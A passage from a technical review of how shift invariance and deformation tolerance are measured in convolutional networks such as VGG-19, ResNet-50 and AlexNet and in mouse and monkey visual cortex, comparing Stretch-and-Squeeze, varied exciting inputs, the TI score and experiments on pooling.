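Their study doesn't settle the dispute over residual connections. In the ResNets, they took activations from inside a block, before the direct path is added, whereas the peaks that Wang and colleagues describe arise in the sum. They also measured agreement with verbal labels, and a layer might separate "striped" from "scaly" without being good at synthesising either.

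On present evidence, the conjecture is probably not the main explanation. ResNet-50 may well have few shift-invariant units, but it can transfer style without gaining more.

### Stretch-and-Squeeze

The template search needs gradients, and it also needs a weight λ that balances variety against activation. Tausani and colleagues avoid both in Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method they published in 2025 and later revised. It starts from a reference image x*, usually one that excites the unit strongly, and looks for an image x that minimises two quantities:

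$$-\|a^{\kappa}(x)-a^{\kappa}(x^*)\|_2 \quad\text{and}\quad |a_u(x)-a_u(x^*)|.$$

The first is the negative distance between the two images at an earlier stage κ, which may be the pixels or any layer before the unit. Minimising it "stretches" the image away from the reference. The second is the change in unit u's response, which the search "squeezes" towards zero.

A generator network turns lists of 4,096 numbers into natural-looking pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm adjusts the lists over up to 500 rounds of 50 pictures each. One picture ranks above another if it is at least as good on both quantities and better on one. If that rule favors neither picture, the one whose response is closer to that of the reference ranks higher. The best 30% determine where the next round searches. Since the algorithm needs only the responses, it could in principle work on living nerve cells.

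Tausani and colleagues compared the method with shifts, rotations and changes of scale in 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The method's search found images at an average distance of 271 from the reference (for 224 by 224 pixel images with values between 0 and 1), and the response fell by 34%. The standard transformations produced images closer to the reference, but the most extreme of them reduced the response substantially more.

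The units may still tolerate shifts as well as they tolerate other changes of similar importance, because shifts produce small pixel distances. The largest possible distance, between a black picture and a white one, is 388. Moving a white disc 40 pixels wide across a black background until it no longer overlaps its old position gives a distance of only 87, while raising the brightness of a whole picture by half the available range gives 194. A search that rewards pixel distance will therefore favour changes in brightness and contrast, which are the main changes Tausani and colleagues saw when they stretched the pixels.

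Tausani and colleagues found that stretching later stages changed the images so differently that a simple classifier could identify the stretched stage from the pixels, almost perfectly for an ordinary ResNet-50 and more than 80% of the time for the adversarially trained one. For the ordinary network, people recognised the object most easily after late-layer stretching. For the adversarially trained network, they did best after pixel stretching and worst after late-layer stretching.

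The changes from late-layer stretching resemble both shifts and deformations. A second copy of an object puts the pattern in a new place, while a new viewpoint moves its parts relative to one another. Pixel stretching also sometimes changed an object's size. Output units may therefore tolerate both shifts and deformations. But Tausani and colleagues identified the changes by eye, and an output unit depends on the whole network, so the result provides little evidence about units in early blocks.

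They also estimated how many independent directions of variation the images contain. For the output unit for chickadees, a kind of small bird, a nonlinear estimate from 500 images per stage gave between 10 and 30, lowest for pixel stretching and highest for the middle layer. Shifts in the plane account for only two directions, so the unit must tolerate many other changes, which could be in deformation, colour, background or anything else the generator can produce.

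Units inside the network are more relevant to shift invariance. Tausani and colleagues tested 50 units in each of two later layers of ResNet-50, both deeper than the blocks in the 2018 study, and stretched the distance between images in pixel space. In their examples, the images from different runs shared a feature in one region and varied elsewhere. This is weak evidence that the units need a feature at a particular place, because the search could gain more distance by changing the background than by moving the feature.

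With a generator that only displaces the pixels of the reference image, the method could search separately for the largest shift and the largest deformation that a unit tolerates.

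## Mouse visual cortex: both properties within one receptive field

The template search needs gradients, which nobody can compute for a living nerve cell. Ding and colleagues therefore trained a convolutional network to imitate the cells of a mouse, ran the search on the network, and showed the resulting images to the same mouse. They used this method to find the cells that tolerate shifts of a texture in only one part of the receptive field.

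### From the mouse to a network and back

On the first day, an awake mouse with its head held still looked at 5,100 grey-scale photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second. Meanwhile, a microscope recorded thousands of cells in the upper layers of the mouse's primary visual cortex, using a protein that glows when calcium rises in an active cell. Overnight, the researchers trained four copies of a network with three convolutional layers to predict every cell's response to an image, and averaged the four predictions. The predictions also accounted for running, pupil size and eye movements. For photographs not used in training, they had a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.71 with the recorded responses, across 33,714 cells in 14 mice.

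For each cell, the search first finds the single best image. It then starts from 20 noisy copies of that image and minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\!\Big(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r^*},\,0\Big)-\lambda\min_{i\neq j}d(x_i,x_j),$$

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image xᵢ, r* is the predicted response to the best image, and d is the pixel distance within the receptive field. The last term is the diversity term of the VGG-19 search. The first term is zero for any image that reaches 85% of the best response, so an image gains nothing from exciting the cell more strongly, and the search can put the rest of its effort into variety. Ding and colleagues kept the set with the largest λ at which even the weakest image reached 85%. They call these images varied exciting inputs.

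They first tried the method on simulated cells. To make the test realistic, they trained networks on 5,000 noisy responses from each simulated cell and searched on those networks instead of the cells' formulas. As in the 2018 test on model cells, the search found patches at different phases only for the complex cells.

In 500 cells from eight mice, the 20 images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, compared with the 85% the network predicted. The researchers had picked cells with high variety for this test, but randomly picked cells in other mice gave similar results. Closeness to the best image alone does not explain these responses. Ding and colleagues also tested randomly altered versions of the best image and natural patches that resembled it. Both sets were closer to the best image in pixel values than any of the varied images, yet they produced only 55% and 63%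 of the varied images' response.

Because an average over 20 images could hide individual failures, the researchers showed ten images per cell 20 times each, for 149 cells in two mice. Of these images, 18% evoked responses significantly below 85% of the best response. But 20 noisy trials are often too few to detect a moderate shortfall. The researchers calculated that they would expect 18% if a typical image evoked 64 to 73% of the best response.

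### Texture cells and bipartite cells

Some cells had 20 almost identical images, as a simple cell would. A small group had stripes at varying phases, like complex cells. For others, the images looked like patches cut from one large texture. Ding and colleagues call these texture cells because they resemble the texture units of artificial networks. Many cells were bipartite, meaning that only part of the image varied. That part showed a different crop of a texture each time, while the rest of the receptive field always contained the same pattern.

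The borders between the kinds of cell are probably not sharp, since the paper's diversity index, which is 0 for an ideal simple cell and 1 for an ideal complex cell, varies continuously across the recorded cells. The paper does not give the number of cells of each kind.

To test the bipartite description, Ding and colleagues built images from it. They identified the variable part from the pixels that differed most across a cell's 20 images. They tried several sizes for this part. For each size, they optimised a texture whose random crops would excite the cell, and filled the rest with the matching piece of the best image. They kept the size that gave the best balance of predicted response and variety. For comparison, they optimised one texture for the whole receptive field, as Cadena and colleagues had done for the shift index. The table gives the mean responses in living mice.

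| Images | Mean response | Relative to |
|---|---|---|
| Texture crops across the whole receptive field | 31% | Varied images |
| Texture crops in one part, fixed pattern in the other | 86% | Varied images |
| Best image without its fixed part | 74% | Best image |
| Best image without its variable part | 33% | Best image |
| Composite with random natural patches as the fixed part | 55% | Original composite |
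| Composite with another cell's texture as the variable part | 74% | Original composite |

The composite images excited the cell far more than the whole-field texture did. Part of this advantage could come simply from their fixed part, which is copied from the best image. But the texture must also contribute, because the fixed part alone gave only 33% of the best response, while the composites gave roughly 65% (86% of 75%).

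The fixed part seems to matter less, because the best image keeps 74% of its effect when that part is masked. This figure probably understates the fixed part's importance, because the masks left traces of it visible. If the masked images were also brought back to standard contrast, like the other stimuli, the remaining part became stronger.

Ding and colleagues tested several other explanations:

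- A bipartite cell might just be halfway between a simple and a complex cell. They modelled this by blending a texture with the best image over the whole receptive field, in varying proportions. The blends were less varied and less effective than the composites.
- Both parts might accept shifted textures, each its own. Images built this way excited the cells less, which suggests that the fixed part really does depend on position.
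- The microscope might mix the light from two neighbouring cells, one simple and one complex. Electrodes, which pick up individual electrical spikes, gave similar indices. Nor did the indices depend on how often two spikes came too close together to be from one cell.
- Eye movements might have taught the network a false tolerance. Networks trained only on trials with little movement gave stable results. A moving eye also shifts the whole image, so it could not easily create tolerance in just one part.
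- The division might reflect the familiar one between the centre of a receptive field and its surround. The centre, which the researchers mapped with small dots, had no consistent spatial relation to either part.

These controls make a recording artefact unlikely, but they don't show whether two parts are enough. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out interactions between the parts.

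In 77% of cells, the variable part also preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues suggest that bipartite cells help to detect the borders of objects. They showed the network over a million crops of bird photographs with hand-marked outlines, and the crops that most excited a cell tended to have the bird's outline along the border between the cell's two parts. They compare the cells to high-low frequency detectors, units in artificial networks that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. The bird results come from the network model, and the researchers did not repeat them in mice.

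They also studied how invariance arises in the cortex, using a dataset that combines the recorded activity of one mouse's cells with an electron-microscope map of their connections. On average, the diversity index was higher in receiving cells than in the cells that sent them signals, by 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for pairs that came within 5 micrometres without connecting. This fits the old idea that cells gain invariance by combining less invariant inputs, but the difference between connected and unconnected pairs is small, and the sample had only 19 sending cells. The index also counts every kind of variation, so it does not show that shift invariance in particular increases.

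### Why one score per unit is not enough

The whole-field texture test is essentially the shift index. On average, the mouse cells would score about 0.31 on it, close to the hand-built simple cell's 0.35. The comparison is rough because the settings differ, but many of the mouse cells have a region that responds to a texture regardless of its offset, which the simple cell lacks.

Intermediate scores are ambiguous too, as two model units illustrate. Both prefer stripes 8 pixels apart, and each averages the responses of its left and right halves. In the uniform unit, each half is an equal mixture of a simple and a complex cell, while the bipartite unit has a complex cell as its left half and a simple cell as its right.

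| Change to the preferred pattern | Uniform unit | Bipartite unit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pattern moves 4 pixels | 50% | 50% |
| Only the left half moves 4 pixels | 75% | 100% |
| Only the right half moves 4 pixels | 75% | 50% |
| Average over all shifts of the whole pattern | 66% | 66% |

The two units respond identically to every shift of the whole pattern, so the experimenter has to move its halves separately to tell them apart.

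Moving one half of the pattern also shifts it relative to the other half. A bipartite cell still responds well when only the texture moves, but it responds poorly when the whole pattern moves, because the part that must stay fixed moves too. It is therefore shift invariant in one region and tolerates one kind of unequal movement across the whole field. This differs somewhat from the smooth local deformation of the earlier sections, since the pattern breaks at the border and the texture can move a long way. Ding and colleagues did not warp the fixed part, so it is unknown whether it tolerates small deformations, as the ring unit in VGG-19 does.

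They define their own score, the bipartite invariance index, as the area under the curve of predicted response against the share of the receptive field that the texture fills. The medians were 0.53 for simulated simple cells, 0.65 for mouse cells and 0.87 for simulated complex cells. The index allows for a fixed part, but because it is a single number, a response that declines steadily can score the same as one that stays high before collapsing.

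Nobody seems to have run the composite test on VGG-19. Some units in the middle of its scatter plots may be bipartite, and others may be moderately invariant throughout.

### What the same approach finds in monkeys

Cadena and colleagues had tried their method on the primary visual cortex of monkeys in 2018, also using a three-layer network trained on recorded responses. They found only simple and complex cells. Since the search could in principle have found other invariances, they concluded that these cells probably have no other major ones. That was a strong conclusion, given that they judged the resulting images by eye and did not show them to the monkeys.

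Separate images also don't show how a cell's preferred images connect. Averaging does not always connect them, since gratings in opposite phases cancel. A complex cell's preferred gratings lie on a circle in the space of images. In *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons*, Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2022) call such a continuous set of preferred images an invariance manifold.

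To find it, they use the method that Ding and colleagues later tried as a variant. They train a small network that takes a pixel's position and an extra coordinate z and returns the pixel's brightness. Each z gives one image, and changing z moves along the manifold. For each value zᵢ, training maximises

$$\frac{r(z_i)}{r^*}+\lambda\log\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{near}}\,e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{distant}}\,e^{s_{ik}/\tau}},$$

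where s is the cosine similarity of two images and τ controls how strongly similarity counts. The second term spreads varied images smoothly along z. For a model complex cell, z came to represent phase. For a model cell invariant to both phase and orientation, two coordinates separated the two changes almost perfectly. In monkeys, the method recovered phase invariance, but only in cells that the researchers had already identified as complex, so this was a check of the method and not a survey.

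Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, learned an invariance manifold for each of the 100 best-predicted cells out of 458 from two macaques. They then shifted, rotated, scaled and sheared each manifold to excite every other cell as strongly as possible, and grouped cells whose manifolds had similar effects. The comparison is asymmetric because a simple cell's single image can fully excite a complex cell, but most of a complex cell's images do not excite a simple cell.

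The two largest groups were simple and complex cells. Three smaller groups preferred more intricate patterns, and one of these responded to checkerboard-like textures. The 2018 conclusion was therefore probably too strong. Each group contained cells from both monkeys, and a second network with a different architecture responded to the first network's manifolds 89% as strongly as to its own. However, Bashiri and colleagues did not show the images to the monkeys, and they say recording artefacts could have produced the groups.

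It is also unclear which invariance the checkerboard cells have. The paper describes it once as tolerance to local alterations and once as tolerance to phase changes in several directions. Sliding two crossed gratings separately only shifts the whole pattern, but sliding three or more separately can change their arrangement. Each manifold had one coordinate, while shifts in a plane need two, so it could trace only a path through the images that a texture cell responds to.

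Neither monkey study reported bipartite cells, perhaps because the species differ. *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice* (Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues) reports that preferred orientation varies within the receptive fields of mouse cells, unlike in the Gabor-like fields of primates. But Ding and colleagues explicitly looked for divided fields, and nobody seems to have applied their composite test to monkey cells.

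### What the network's errors could hide

A median correlation of 0.71 means that the network explains about half of the predictable variation in a typical cell's responses to photographs. Showing the images to the mouse reveals only some of the network's errors. If the network overestimates a response, the cell responds less than predicted on the second day, which may be why the average was 75% and not 85%. If it underestimates a response, the search rejects the image and the mouse never sees it. The varied images can therefore miss real invariances, and some apparently simple cells may tolerate changes that the network did not learn.

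Networks trained on the same recordings can share the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The mouse network also received the photographs at only 64 by 36 pixels, so it could not learn about tolerance to finer detail.

The choice of cells adds a bias. Ding and colleagues left out cells with unreliable or poorly predicted responses, which removed about a fifth of the candidates in most mice and four fifths in one. Bashiri and colleagues kept fewer than a quarter of their cells. Cells with an unusual invariance may be especially hard to predict, and if so, they would be excluded before the search began.

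## AlexNet: a different test in which shift invariance rises with depth

The shift index and the experiments on mouse cells both depend on how strongly a unit or cell responds after a pattern has moved. Physiologists who study later stages of the visual system often ask instead whether a cell still prefers the same shapes. Shift invariance tended to fall with depth in VGG-19, but Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, applied this second criterion to AlexNet and found that invariance rises from layer to layer.

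AlexNet made the first large gains on ImageNet, in 2012. It has five convolutional layers, Conv1 to Conv5, and three fully connected layers, FC6 to FC8. FC8 has one unit for each of the 1,000 classes.

### Testing units as if they were nerve cells

The stimuli came from experiments on area V4 in macaque monkeys. They were 51 simple closed shapes with different bulges and dents in their outlines, each at up to eight rotations, which gave 362 images. Pospisil and colleagues drew them in white on black. The largest shape, a circle, was 32 pixels across in an image 227 pixels wide.

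AlexNet has more than 1.5 million units, but most are copies of one another at different positions. The researchers therefore took only the unit at the centre of each feature map, plus all units in the fully connected layers, for a total of 22,096. This total includes a channel's output several times, for instance before and after negative values are set to zero. The convolutional layers have only 1,376 channels, and more than four fifths of the 22,096 units belong to the fully connected layers. To compare layers, the researchers used each layer's first output, before negative values are set to zero.

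About 13% of units responded to none of the shapes and 7% to only one. The researchers excluded units that responded to far fewer or far more shapes than V4 cells do. They also left out Conv1, because its 11-pixel-wide receptive fields are too small to hold the shapes.

They then moved all 362 shapes sideways, up to 50 pixels either way in steps of 2 pixels, and compared each unit's responses across positions. A high correlation between its responses at the centre and at another position means that it still prefers the same shapes. One V4 cell responded less when 56 shapes moved by a sixth of its receptive field, but its responses at the two positions had a correlation of 0.97.

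The shape preferences of unit 113 in Conv2, by contrast, changed with position. With the shapes in the centre, it preferred those with a sharp point at the upper left. When they moved 13 pixels left, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but the correlation was close to zero. The photographs that excited it most contained lines at one orientation. The unit probably responds to a slanted line at a certain place in its receptive field, and moving the shapes changes which of them have such a line there.

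To get one score per unit, Pospisil and colleagues combined all pairs of positions at which the whole set of shapes fits into the receptive field:

$$\mathrm{TI} = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\operatorname{Cov}(p_i,p_j)}{\sum_{i\neq j}\operatorname{SD}(p_i)\,\operatorname{SD}(p_j)},$$

where pᵢ is the list of responses at position i, Cov is the covariance, SD is the standard deviation, and TI stands for translation invariance. The score is 1 if the preferences agree perfectly everywhere and 0 if they are unrelated. If a unit's response is always the product of a preference for the shape and a factor for the position, TI is 1 even when the factor becomes very small.

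Positions with weak responses count for less in TI than in a plain average of correlations. Suppose a unit's responses vary equally strongly at two positions and a fifth as strongly at a third. If its preferences agree perfectly between the first two positions but are unrelated to those at the third, the average correlation is 0.33, but TI is 0.71. A unit can therefore score fairly high even if its preferences do not hold near the edge of its receptive field.

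### The rise from Conv2 to FC8

Pospisil and colleagues plotted the distribution of TI for each layer, and the curves move towards higher values from Conv2 to FC8. They did not list the medians, but they gave the scores of 16 example units. The table adds receptive field widths, which follow from AlexNet's filter sizes and pooling.

| Layer | Width of the receptive field, in pixels | Largest shape as a share of that width | TI of example units |
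|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 51 | 63% | 0.70, 0.76, 0.81 |
| Conv3 | 99 | 32% | 0.74, 0.79, 0.90 |
| Conv4 | 131 | 24% | 0.77 |
| Conv5 | 163 | 20% | 0.85, 0.89 |
| FC6 | whole image | 14% | 0.89 |
| FC7 | whole image | 14% | 0.89, 0.91, 0.92 |
| FC8 | whole image | 14% | 0.91, 0.91, 0.93 |

The examples come from the units that most resembled V4 cells, and high TI was one of the criteria, so typical units probably score lower. TI also varies widely within a layer, and even in Conv2 a few units have high TI.

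Two units that detect circles have some of the lower TI scores in the middle layers. Unit 334 in Conv3 (0.74) responds to many kinds of round object near the centre of its receptive field, and unit 203 in Conv4 (0.77) responds to vehicle wheels there. Circular forms away from the centre suppress both units. They resemble the ring unit in channel 22 of VGG-19, which also responds only when the circle is in a fixed place. AlexNet evidently has shape units too, and TI tends to rise with depth but varies widely among units.

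The paper's editor had written that shift invariance was no surprise in a convolutional network, since such networks are designed to have it. In their published reply, Pospisil and colleagues noted that in an AlexNet with random weights, units in the fully connected layers very rarely exceeded the median TI of the same layers after training. Like the random-weight control for VGG-19, this shows that the architecture alone does not make single units invariant.

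In a preliminary analysis by Pospisil and colleagues, units whose weights varied little across positions tended to have higher TI, though the relation was weaker in higher layers.

To compare AlexNet with the brain, they reanalysed recordings from 39 V4 cells. Only the last four layers, Conv5 to FC8, had median TIs close to or above that of the V4 cells. Random variation in a cell's responses lowers its TI, and AlexNet's responses have none. The researchers simulated perfectly invariant cells with noisy responses to estimate the largest effect this could have had, and correcting for it did not change the result. The two tests still differed in the number of shapes and positions, as the monkeys saw at most 56 shapes at three to five positions.

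### Earlier and later measurements

The oldest of these findings comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who in 2009 tested a two-layer convolutional deep belief network, a type of network that learns from photographs without labels and has pooling built in. Their invariance score is about 100 for a unit that fires at every transformed copy of its preferred inputs. For gratings at different phases, the mean score rose from 68.7 in the first layer to 95.3 in the second, so second-layer units fired at nearly every phase.

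They also used videos in which the scene moves sideways, and tested whether a unit that fires strongly at one frame also fires in the five frames before and after. The score rose from 15.2 in the first layer to 23.0 in the second. Receptive fields are nearly three times as wide in the second layer, so the same movement covered a much smaller share of each field.

Their other networks were stacked autoencoders, in which the first layer learns to reconstruct the input and each later layer learns to reconstruct the output of the layer below. From the first to the third layer, the units became more invariant to rotation but slightly less invariant to shifts. Every unit in every layer depends on the same patch of 14 by 14 pixels. Shift invariance thus rose with depth only in the networks whose receptive fields grew. The two kinds of network also differed in pooling and weight sharing, so this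 comparison cannot show that the size of the receptive field is the cause.

Zeiler and Fergus tested whole layers of a network similar to AlexNet. They shifted five photographs vertically and computed the Euclidean distance between the layer's activations before and after the shift. In the first layer, even a small shift changed the activations greatly. In layer 7, the second fully connected layer, the distance was smaller and grew roughly in proportion to the shift.

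Comparing these distances between layers is uncertain because activations in different layers can have different scales, but the difference in the shape of the two curves does not depend on scale. An abrupt change is also expected from first-layer units that behave like simple cells, since a quarter-cycle shift silences them. The test covers only the bottom and top of the network, so it cannot show what happens in the middle, where Cadena and colleagues measured the shift index. Stability in layer 7 is also not the same as shift consistency, which concerns the predicted class.

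Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, measured how strongly single units' shape preferences correlated across positions in the last three layers of AlexNet and of VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19. In the last two layers of both networks, the average correlations were similar to those reported for cells in the inferotemporal cortex. So a VGG network also has units near its output whose preferences persist across shifts. All three layers are fully connected, so the result does not show whether this is true of units in the convolutional layers.

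The early evidence for a rise is mixed. Pospisil and colleagues cite two studies from 2016 that used the score of Goodfellow and colleagues. One averaged the score over several kinds of transformation in a network similar to AlexNet and found a weak, irregular increase with depth. The other found no systematic trend in a version of AlexNet. In their reply to the reviewers, Pospisil and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to inconsistent definitions and a lack of careful controls.

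Later studies used newer measures, but mostly applied them to layers rather than single units. Myburgh, Mouton and Davel (2021), in *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs*, trained small networks with three convolutional layers on handwritten digits and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They shifted each test image by up to 10 pixels in both directions and computed the cosine similarity between the outputs before and after the shift. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two lists of outputs are the same apart from a common factor.

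Cosine similarity was higher after the fully connected layers than after the last convolutional layer, which suggests that the fully connected layers contribute more to shift invariance. However, some of the difference may come from the number of dimensions, since the network's final output has ten values and the last feature maps have hundreds. Myburgh and colleagues note that cosine similarity tends to fall as the number of dimensions rises.

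Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, corrected for another problem. An untrained network may produce nearly the same activations for every image, and it would then appear perfectly invariant. They therefore compared the similarity T between shifted copies of the same object with the similarity U between different objects:

$$I = \frac{T-U}{1-U}.$$

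If T is 0.95 and U is 0.94, for example, the score is only 0.17. The objects were 50 pixels wide on a black canvas of 224 pixels. In the second-to-last layer of untrained networks, including AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, the score was nearly always below 0.2. After the networks were trained on images with objects all over the canvas, the score averaged 0.83 for sets of objects not used in training. This supports the finding that AlexNet's units acquire their invariance in training, and suggests that the training images must show objects in many positions.

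*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) proposed further measures that apply to the internal activations of any neural network. Researchers still have not agreed on a single measure, so the results are hard to combine into one curve of invariance against depth.

### Preserved preferences and preserved responses

A small example makes it easier to compare the rise in AlexNet with the fall in VGG-19. In it, two units give the same responses to three centred shapes, A, B and C.

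| | A | B | C | Mean response | Correlation with the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both units, shapes in the centre | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 | |
| First unit, shapes shifted | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second unit, shapes shifted | 8 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

After the shift, the first unit gives 50% of its original response to A, the preferred shape, and the second gives 80%. The second unit is therefore more invariant when measured by response level. When measured by correlation, however, the first unit is perfectly invariant and the second is not invariant at all, because the second no longer distinguishes A from C. Unit 113 in Conv2 of AlexNet is a real unit that behaves like the second one.

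The shift index measures response level, and TI measures preference. A network's shift index could therefore fall while its TI rises if its higher units respond less to a displaced pattern but still rank patterns in the same order. The two 2016 studies make this more plausible, because their score also depends on response level and rose little or not at all in networks like AlexNet. But neither study used the same stimuli or range of shifts as Pospisil and colleagues, so the measure may not be the only reason for the difference.

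### Small shapes and full receptive fields

The two tests also use patterns of different sizes. The templates and crops for VGG-19 filled most of the receptive field. In Conv5 of AlexNet, the largest shape covers only a fifth of the field's width, so it can move a long way and still be entirely inside the field.

Using a shape of fixed size also makes the test different in each layer. Conv2 combines outputs of Conv1 that each cover a small piece of a shape's outline, so moving the shape by 16 pixels puts a different piece in the same place. Conv5 combines outputs of Conv4 whose receptive fields are 131 pixels wide, so each can cover the whole shape before and after the shift. Part of the rise in TI may therefore come from using 32-pixel shapes in every layer. Pospisil and colleagues report that larger shapes did not substantially change their results, but the larger size they describe, 64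 pixels, is only 39% of the width of a Conv5 field. In the original V4 experiments, shape size was proportional to each cell's receptive field.

Small white shapes are also far from what the higher units respond to best. For the ten most V4-like units in each layer, Pospisil and colleagues compared the strongest response to a photograph with the strongest response to a shape. The response to the photograph was about twice as strong in Conv2 to Conv4, four to five times as strong in FC6 and FC7, and more than eight times as strong in FC8. High TI in those layers means that weak responses to simple shapes keep their order when the shapes move, but it does not guarantee that a unit responds just as strongly when its preferred object moves.

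### A 16-pixel shift in two receptive fields

A unit in conv3_1 of VGG-19 has a receptive field 24 pixels wide, and one in Conv5 of AlexNet has a field about 160 pixels wide. If each unit's preferences are the same at every position in its field, and its response falls off from the centre as a Gaussian with a standard deviation σ of a quarter of the field's width, then σ is 6 pixels for the first unit and 40 for the second. The response to a small shape at a distance d from the centre is then exp(−d²/2σ²) of its value at the centre.

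| | 24-pixel field | 160-pixel field |
|---|---|---|
| A 16-pixel shift as a share of the field | 67% | 10% |
| Part of a field-filling pattern still inside after 16 pixels | 33% | 90% |
| Response to a small shape after 16 pixels | 3% | 92% |
| Response to a small shape after 10% of the field | 92% | 92% |
| Correlation of preferences after 16 pixels | 1 | 1 |

The second unit seems far more invariant when shifts are measured in pixels, but the two units are identical relative to their receptive fields. Tests that measure response level under the same movement in every layer, such as those using the videos of Goodfellow and colleagues, would therefore show invariance rising with depth even if units in all layers behaved like these two. The shift index can err in the opposite direction, because its offsets grow with the receptive field.

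The change of scale cannot produce the rise in TI, because a response that only weakens away from the centre leaves TI at 1 in both units. So the preferences themselves must become more stable with depth. In the Conv2 average, the correlation falls much faster than the response as the shapes leave the centre. In Conv4, the two curves are much closer, and in FC7 the correlation hardly falls even for shifts larger than the shapes. Pospisil and colleagues conclude that invariance increases relative to the size of the receptive field as well as in pixels. They could test this only partly for Conv5, because their largest shift of 50 pixels is well short of the field's edge, about 81 pixels from the centre.

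### How much of the disagreement remains

Most of the apparent contradiction comes from the studies' use of different measures. Higher units can preserve their preferences among small shapes and still lose more of their response than lower units do when a pattern that fills the receptive field moves by a given fraction of its width. The studies also cover different ranges, since the VGG-19 indices stop at conv3_4, whose receptive fields are slightly narrower than those of Conv2 in AlexNet. Even with a common measure, invariance could fall through the early layers of a network and rise again later.

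The results for the middle layers are harder to reconcile. Conv3, Conv4 and Conv5 of AlexNet have no pooling layers between them, and neither do the four conv3 layers of VGG-19. Yet TI rises across the AlexNet layers, while the shift index tends to fall across those of VGG-19. Preferences can therefore become more stable without pooling, but the lack of pooling may still limit how steady the response level stays under a shift. The difference could also come from the networks or from the size of their receptive fields. Neither Cadena and colleagues nor Pospisil and colleagues ran the other group's test.

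The AlexNet experiment also doesn't show how units with high TI respond to deformation, because all the shapes moved rigidly. The output unit for red wolves has a TI of 0.91, and Pospisil and colleagues describe such units as responding to a wolf in many poses, which suggests that some units near the output tolerate both shifts and deformation. To compare the two networks directly, an experimenter could scale the shapes to each unit's receptive field, shift them by the same fractions of its width, and record both the correlation and the response to the preferred shape. Slightly warping the same shapes would show whether the units that keep their preferences after a shift also keep them after a deformation.

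## Networks with and without pooling: where deformation tolerance comes from

Experiments show that networks without pooling layers can learn deformation tolerance through training. Pooling, which VGG-19, AlexNet and ResNet-50 all use, has long been the standard explanation for both deformation tolerance and shift invariance. If it fully explained both, units with more of one property should have more of the other, but Cadena and colleagues' indices of the two properties are anticorrelated in VGG-19.

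### How pooling got its reputation

The idea goes back to Hubel and Wiesel's work on complex cells. In 1982, Fukushima and Miyake described the neocognitron, a pattern-recognition network that stacks several stages, each tolerant of small local deformations. LeCun and colleagues used the same principle in 1990 in a network that read handwritten digits. After each stage of feature extraction, another layer averaged neighbouring outputs and reduced the resolution. They wrote that this layer gave "a certain level of invariance to distortions and translations".

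The same explanation still appears in introductions to the subject. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes pooling as helping to make features robust to small translations and distortions, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says that max pooling provides a small amount of local translation invariance. This is correct for a single pooling window, but it does not show that pooling layers account for most of a trained network's tolerance. By 2018, many networks were built without most of the pooling layers used in earlier designs, and they classified photographs at least as well.

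### Networks that differ only in how they downsample

In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) compared networks that differed only in their downsampling layers. All were variants of VGG, with blocks of 3-by-3 convolutions. After each block, a downsampling layer halved the width and height of the feature maps in one of five ways.

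| Downsampling layer | What it does with each 2-by-2 block |
|---|---|
| Max-pool | Keeps the largest value |
| Average-pool | Takes the mean |
| Subsample | Keeps the top-left value |
| Strided | Applies a learned 2-by-2 filter |
| Strided-ReLU | Applies a learned 2-by-2 filter, normalises the result and replaces negative values by zero |

The researchers trained all five versions on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where training takes far more computation, they compared only max-pool and strided-ReLU. They repeated every experiment five times, each time with different starting weights and a different order of training images.

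To deform an ImageNet image, they placed a 5 by 5 grid of control points on it and moved each point randomly by up to 10 pixels in each direction. A thin-plate spline turned these 25 movements into a smooth displacement field for the whole image. For the smaller CIFAR-10 images, they used a 3 by 3 grid and moved the points by at most 2 pixels.

They then compared each layer's activations r before and after the deformation τ, using

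$$\frac{d_{\cos}\big(r(x),\,r(\tau(x))\big)}{\operatorname{median}\,d_{\cos}\big(r(x),\,r(y)\big)},$$

where d_cos is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) and x and y are different photographs. If a warp changes the activations by 0.1 and two random photographs typically differ by 0.5, the sensitivity is 0.2. Like Biscione and Bowers's correction, the denominator allows for layers that hardly distinguish between images. The reported values are averages over 128 photographs.

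Before training, networks with max pooling were less sensitive to deformation than networks without it, as the traditional explanation predicts. After training, the difference had almost disappeared. On ImageNet, networks with and without pooling had very similar sensitivity in every layer, and on CIFAR-10 all five versions of the network converged to a similar pattern of sensitivity.

The subsampling version is especially informative because subsampling has no weights to learn and discards three values out of four, so the tolerance must come from the ordinary convolutions. A strided layer can learn four equal weights, which makes it equivalent to average pooling, so a network with strided layers might be tolerant only because it has relearned pooling. All of the networks averaged each feature map over all positions just before the final classification, but the measurements cover only the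 layers before that step.

The sensitivity curves combine shift invariance and deformation tolerance in proportions that change with depth, because the effect of the warp depends on the size of the receptive field. If the grid reaches the edges of a 224-pixel photograph, the control points are 56 pixels apart. The content of a receptive field 24 pixels wide then typically shifts as a whole by 3 to 6 pixels in each direction, while its edges move by less than 2 pixels relative to its centre, so the warp is mostly a shift for a unit in an early layer. For a unit whose receptive field covers the photograph, the movements of the 25 control points largely cancel and leave an overall shift of about 1 pixel, so the warp is almost entirely deformation.

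### Does training remove tolerance?

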